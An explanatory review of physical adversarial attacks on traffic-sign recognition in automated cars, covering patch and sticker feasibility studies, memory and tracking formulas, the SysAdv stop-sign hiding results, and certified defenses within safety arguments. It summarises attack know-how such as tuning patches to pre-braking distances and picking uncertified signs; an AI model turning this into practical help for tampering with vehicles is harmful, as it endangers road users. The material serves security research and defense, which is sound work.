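*Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* (Hamon and Junklewitz, 2023) examines how hard it is to carry out a published attack. Hamon and Junklewitz work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and have expertise in AI and cybersecurity. They chose GRAPHITE, an attack framework with public code, and gave the attacker full knowledge of the network.

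GRAPHITE starts with a pattern over the whole sign and optimizes it under 100 simulated changes in viewpoint and lighting. Once the pattern works in at least 80% of them, GRAPHITE removes the areas with the least influence and optimizes the rest again. It repeats this until the attack fails, and keeps the last pattern that worked.

On ten classes of German signs, the public code produced patterns that worked in 77.5% of simulated variants. Hamon and Junklewitz's own version reached 75.4%. When they replaced the set of simulated changes with a different one, success fell to 55.0%, so the patterns seem to depend partly on the conditions used to design them. Further distortions reduced success as follows:

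| Change to the attacked image | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| Brighter image | 35% |
| Different perspective | 23% |
| Patch turned by 5 degrees, colors shifted, image brighter and more saturated, different perspective | 7% |

They also printed patterns on ordinary A4 paper and attached them to a real European stop sign in a laboratory. Changes in lighting had little effect, but a small change in the camera's angle could make the attack succeed or fail. They concluded that such attacks are hard to carry out on real roads without significant resources and knowledge.

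That conclusion rests on one framework and a limited amount of time. Eykholt and colleagues' drive-by tests and Ma and colleagues' posters show that a determined team can succeed outdoors. Hamon and Junklewitz also spent much of their effort finding undocumented settings and fixing errors in the public code, work that other attackers could skip once somebody releases a reliable tool.

### Removing, covering or replacing the sign

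An attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can unscrew it or cover it with a bag. An attacker who wants to change a speed limit can bolt a well-made 80 sign over the 30. A certificate does not help in these cases, because a missing or covered sign leaves the classifier nothing to classify, and a classifier that labels the false 80 sign "80" is working correctly. Hamon and Junklewitz point out that an elaborate attack is unlikely if a simpler one has the same effect, and that even random changes to a sign might be enough.

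However, these cheap methods also affect human drivers, who will probably report them. *The Outline of Deception* notes that a covered sign is unlikely to go unnoticed for long. An adversarial sticker leaves the sign readable for people, so it could stay up for weeks and affect every passing car with the vulnerable software. Ma and colleagues generated a pattern in 27 minutes of computing, and anyone with the file can print more copies. Ma and colleagues also note that a poster resembling an advertisement does not break traffic regulations the way a defaced sign does.

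This reply makes sticker attacks plausible for someone who wants to harm automated cars in particular without being noticed. But it supports the use of certificates only where the inconspicuous attack is also small, like McAfee's strip of tape, which many people overlooked.

Hamon and Junklewitz say their assessment would change substantially if an attack hit a whole fleet, for example through remote access to the cars or to the servers that supply their firmware. Patch certificates would be of little use against such an attack, because an intruder who can edit camera images is not limited to one small region, and one who controls the firmware can remove the defense.

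### From test images to the road

Certified accuracy is an average over a test set, so it depends on the mix of images in that set. A car sees a sign at many sizes, because the sign's width in pixels is s = fL/D for focal length f, real width L and distance D. In a 2023 paper on driving systems, Wang and colleagues use this relation to calculate how often each size occurs. For a car at constant speed v with a camera that records η frames per second, the number of frames per pixel of size is

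ηLf / (vs²).

Small views are therefore much more common than large ones. In the earlier camera example, a 75 cm sign is 25 pixels wide at 60 meters, 50 pixels at 30 meters and 200 pixels at 7.5 meters. Between 60 and 7.5 meters, the sign is less than 50 pixels wide in 57% of the frames.

Suppose a defense certifies 30% of the views below 50 pixels and 80% of the larger ones. If every size from 25 to 200 pixels is equally common in the test set, certified accuracy is 73%. Certified accuracy is 51% over the frames a car would record.

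The 30% and 80% figures are invented, but distance does affect detection. In outdoor recordings by Wang and colleagues, YOLO v2 found an unaltered stop sign in every frame at 5 to 10 meters, in 71% of frames at 10 to 15 meters, in 31% at 15 to 20 meters, and in none beyond that.

The attacker's choice of sign is a more serious problem for premise 3. A certified accuracy of 60% means that a sign picked at random has a 60% chance of being certified. But an attacker who knows the defense can photograph the signs along a route, run the certification procedure on each picture and pick a sign that has no certificate. If 40 of a town's 100 signs lack one, the defense leaves the attacker 40 signs to try instead of 100.

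A carmaker could run the same search first, using recordings from its own cars to find which signs lack certificates. The cars could then rely more on map data at those places.

### Signs that the car remembers

Premise 4 concerns what the car does with a series of labels. In the 2025 study, Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory in every run and cleared it only after passing its position, a design the team calls spatial memorization. By comparison, an ordinary object tracker usually drops an object within three seconds. The fourth car, which read only stop signs, never kept the sign in memory.

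The design suits the way signs work, because a new speed limit applies only from the sign onward. The three cars that read speed limits therefore displayed the number as they passed the sign.

This is why an attack that hides a sign fails if the car detects and stores the sign even once, but an attack that creates a false sign needs only one detection to succeed. The car then keeps the false sign stored until it has driven past.

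Wang and colleagues express this in two formulas. They divide the detection distance d into n stretches and measure the attack's success rate fᵢ over the frames in each stretch. If the reader needs a time t to store a sign, the car travels a distance vt in that time. The reader therefore has d/(vt) chances to store the sign, or d/(nvt) per stretch. The success rates for the whole approach are

hiding a sign: SysHA = ∏ᵢ fᵢ^(d/(nvt))

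creating a false sign: SysAA = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − fᵢ)^(d/(nvt)),

where ∏ means multiplying over all stretches. If an attack works in half the frames everywhere and the reader has five chances, hiding succeeds in 0.5⁵ = 3% of approaches and a false sign in 97%.

The RP2 attack on YOLO v2 shows how misleading an average over frames can be. It hid the stop sign in 100% of frames at 25 to 30 meters but in only 10% at 5 to 10 meters. The average over all six stretches was 56.8%. At 30 miles per hour, with half a second needed to store a sign, the formula gives 2.3%. Wang and colleagues averaged such results over three speeds and storage times from 0.05 to 1 second:

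| Hiding attack | Attacker's knowledge | Average over frames | Whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | full | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | full | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Jia and Lu | full | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| All three, average over six other detectors | none | 39.1% | 12.6% |

Zhao and colleagues' false-sign attack had a success rate of 87.6% over a whole approach when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, and 64.2% on unfamiliar detectors. But with full knowledge, it worked in only about a third as many frames as their hiding attack.

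The formulas multiply the success rates, which assumes that the chances are independent. Dependence between stretches could raise RP2's result, but not above 10%, its success rate on the weakest stretch. If a carmaker made the reader wait longer before storing a sign, false signs would become harder to create and real ones easier to hide. With two chances instead of five, the rates in the 50% example would be 75% for creating a false sign and 25% for hiding a real one.

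Even without a certificate, spatial memorization helps against hidden signs, but it makes false signs more damaging. Its effect on changed labels depends on the software. The car displays the speed limit read from the most distant view if the software keeps the first label it stores, or from the nearest view if later labels replace earlier ones.

### Five frames of one stop sign

Suppose a car classifies five frames of a stop sign, and each frame has a 60% chance of being certified. The table gives the chance that the certificates guarantee the right outcome under three rules. The middle column treats the frames as independent, and the last column assumes that either all five are certified or none is.

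| What the car needs | Independent frames | Identical frames |
|---|---|---|
| "Stop" in at least one frame | 1 − 0.4⁵ = 99.0% | 60% |
| "Stop" in at least three frames | 68.3% | 60% |
| "Stop" in all five frames | 0.6⁵ = 7.8% | 60% |

The top row applies to a reader that stores "stop" as soon as it reads it and ignores any conflicting label. The bottom row applies if a single wrong label is enough to cause harm.

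Neighboring frames are far from independent, because they show the same sign in the same light, with the same dirt and the same sticker. PatchCleanser's masks also cover roughly the same parts of the sign at every distance, so a mask that hides the digits of a speed limit at 20 meters will probably hide them at 19. The 99.0% figure is therefore far too optimistic for five consecutive frames.

Engineers can certify a whole approach to a sign by filming it with no sticker on the sign and running the certification procedure on every frame. If three of five frames have a certificate for "stop", a majority vote gives "stop" whatever a permitted sticker does to the other two. The share of filmed approaches that pass this test is a certified accuracy per approach, and it does not require the frames to be independent. The figure is cautious because the proof covers attackers who change the pattern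 in every frame, which a printed sticker cannot do. The result holds only if the detector still finds the sign and the tracker assigns all five crops to it.

### From missed signs to missed stops

A car can still stop for a sign that its detector misses in many frames. Wang and colleagues (2023) printed stop signs with published hiding patterns, filmed them from 45 to 4 meters away, and fed the measured detection rates into a simulation of the whole driving pipeline. The attacks hid the sign in up to 71.2% of frames, but the simulated car never ran a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour.

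The attacks were weakest at distances where the car still had time to brake. At 30 miles per hour, the car needed about 15 meters to stop. YOLO v3 still detected a sign with Zhao and colleagues' pattern on it in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 meters, so the tracker kept track of the sign and the car stopped.

Wang and colleagues designed the SysAdv attack around this weakness. It optimizes the pattern only for distances from where the detector first detects the sign to where it is too late to brake. Within that range, it weights each apparent size in proportion to 1/s², as in the frame calculation above. The table shows the share of runs in which the car drove past the stop line.

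| Pattern and detector | Frames with the sign hidden, original → SysAdv | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 71.2% → 87.8% | 0% → 100% | no result | no result |
| Jia and Lu, YOLO v3 | 53.3% → 70.4% | 0% → 40% | 0% → 100% | no result |
| Jia and Lu, YOLO v5 | 41.0% → 62.3% | 0% → 10% | 0% → 80% | 0% → 100% |

The 10% required an extra smoothing step in the design of the pattern. On YOLO v5, a 21-point increase in the per-frame rate raised violations at 35 miles per hour from none of the ten runs to all ten. The average per-frame rate is therefore a poor guide to the danger, and average certified accuracy probably is too, since a certificate at 8 meters cannot help a car that needs 15 meters to stop.

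The simulation probably understates the effect of the original attacks somewhat, because it dropped each detection independently at random, while real misses come in longer runs. One of the trackers deletes a sign after six missed frames in a row. If an attack hides the sign in 60% of frames independently, any given six consecutive frames are all misses only about 5% of the time.

The simulated tracker had no spatial memorization, which may have made the attack more effective than it would be on a real car. SysAdv also requires full knowledge of the detector. The later tests on production cars left it out because nobody had shown that it works on unfamiliar detectors, so the strongest of these hiding attacks remains untested on such cars.

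These experiments tested detectors without a certified defense. Wang and colleagues called it imperative to measure how existing defenses, especially those with proofs, perform in a complete driving system, but left this to future work. Xiang and colleagues leave open whether a whole system would be easier to certify, because one module can back up another, or harder, because it is more complex.

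### Certificates in a safety argument

The maker of an automated vehicle has to argue that the remaining risk is reasonable in the conditions it designed the vehicle for, called the operational design domain. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) divides such a safety argument into parts about the product, the development process, compliance with standards and laws, the context, and the soundness of the argument itself.

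Certified accuracy is evidence about the product. For PatchCleanser with mask-aware training on German signs, it supports a claim like this: on about 60% of crops similar to the test images, no square sticker covering up to 2.4% of the crop can change the correct label. The step from there to safety involves several other quantities:

rate of unsafe events = rate of attacks × share of attacks that give the car a wrong sign × share of wrong signs that lead to unsafe driving.

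Certified accuracy helps limit only the middle factor, and only for attacks within the threat model. Run-time certificates can add evidence about individual images, but they assume the same maximum sticker size.

To make the 60% relevant to a particular car, its maker needs recordings of complete approaches in the countries, weather and light in which the car will drive. The maker should report results separately for each type of sign, because an average can hide a type with no certificates at all. It should also report separate results for the stretch of road before the last possible braking point.

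Physical tests have to cover the parts that the proof leaves out, such as the camera, the detector, the cropping and the tracker. They should be run at normal driving speeds and include false signs and stickers larger than the certified size. Three runs per attack are too few, because testers need 59 runs without a success to conclude with 95% confidence that an attack works less than 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues estimated that even 30 runs per sign would take at least ten hours per car, during which the daylight changes completely.

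Checking sign readings against a map can reveal a wrong speed limit or a missing stop sign, although the map may not include temporary signs at roadworks. Wang and colleagues looked for such checks in the websites and manuals of 13 car brands that offer sign reading, and for 12 of them found only cameras mentioned. Websites and manuals are weak evidence of what the software does, but a safety argument cannot rely on an undocumented map check.

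Other sensors help more with detecting obstacles than with reading signs. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* simulated attacks on OpenPilot's steering and distance keeping. The results showed that it is important to give automatic emergency braking its own sensors, which the attack cannot affect. Such a system can prevent a collision with a car ahead, but it would not brake for a missed stop sign at a junction where it detects no obstacle. The simulations also showed that safety features can conflict, so engineers have to test them together.

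The car also needs a fixed response to an alarm or a missing certificate. For a speed limit, it could use the limit on the map and tell the driver that the sign is uncertain. For a possible stop sign, it could slow down early enough to stop without braking hard. The maker would have to test these responses on clean signs as well as attacked ones, since clean signs will cause most alarms.
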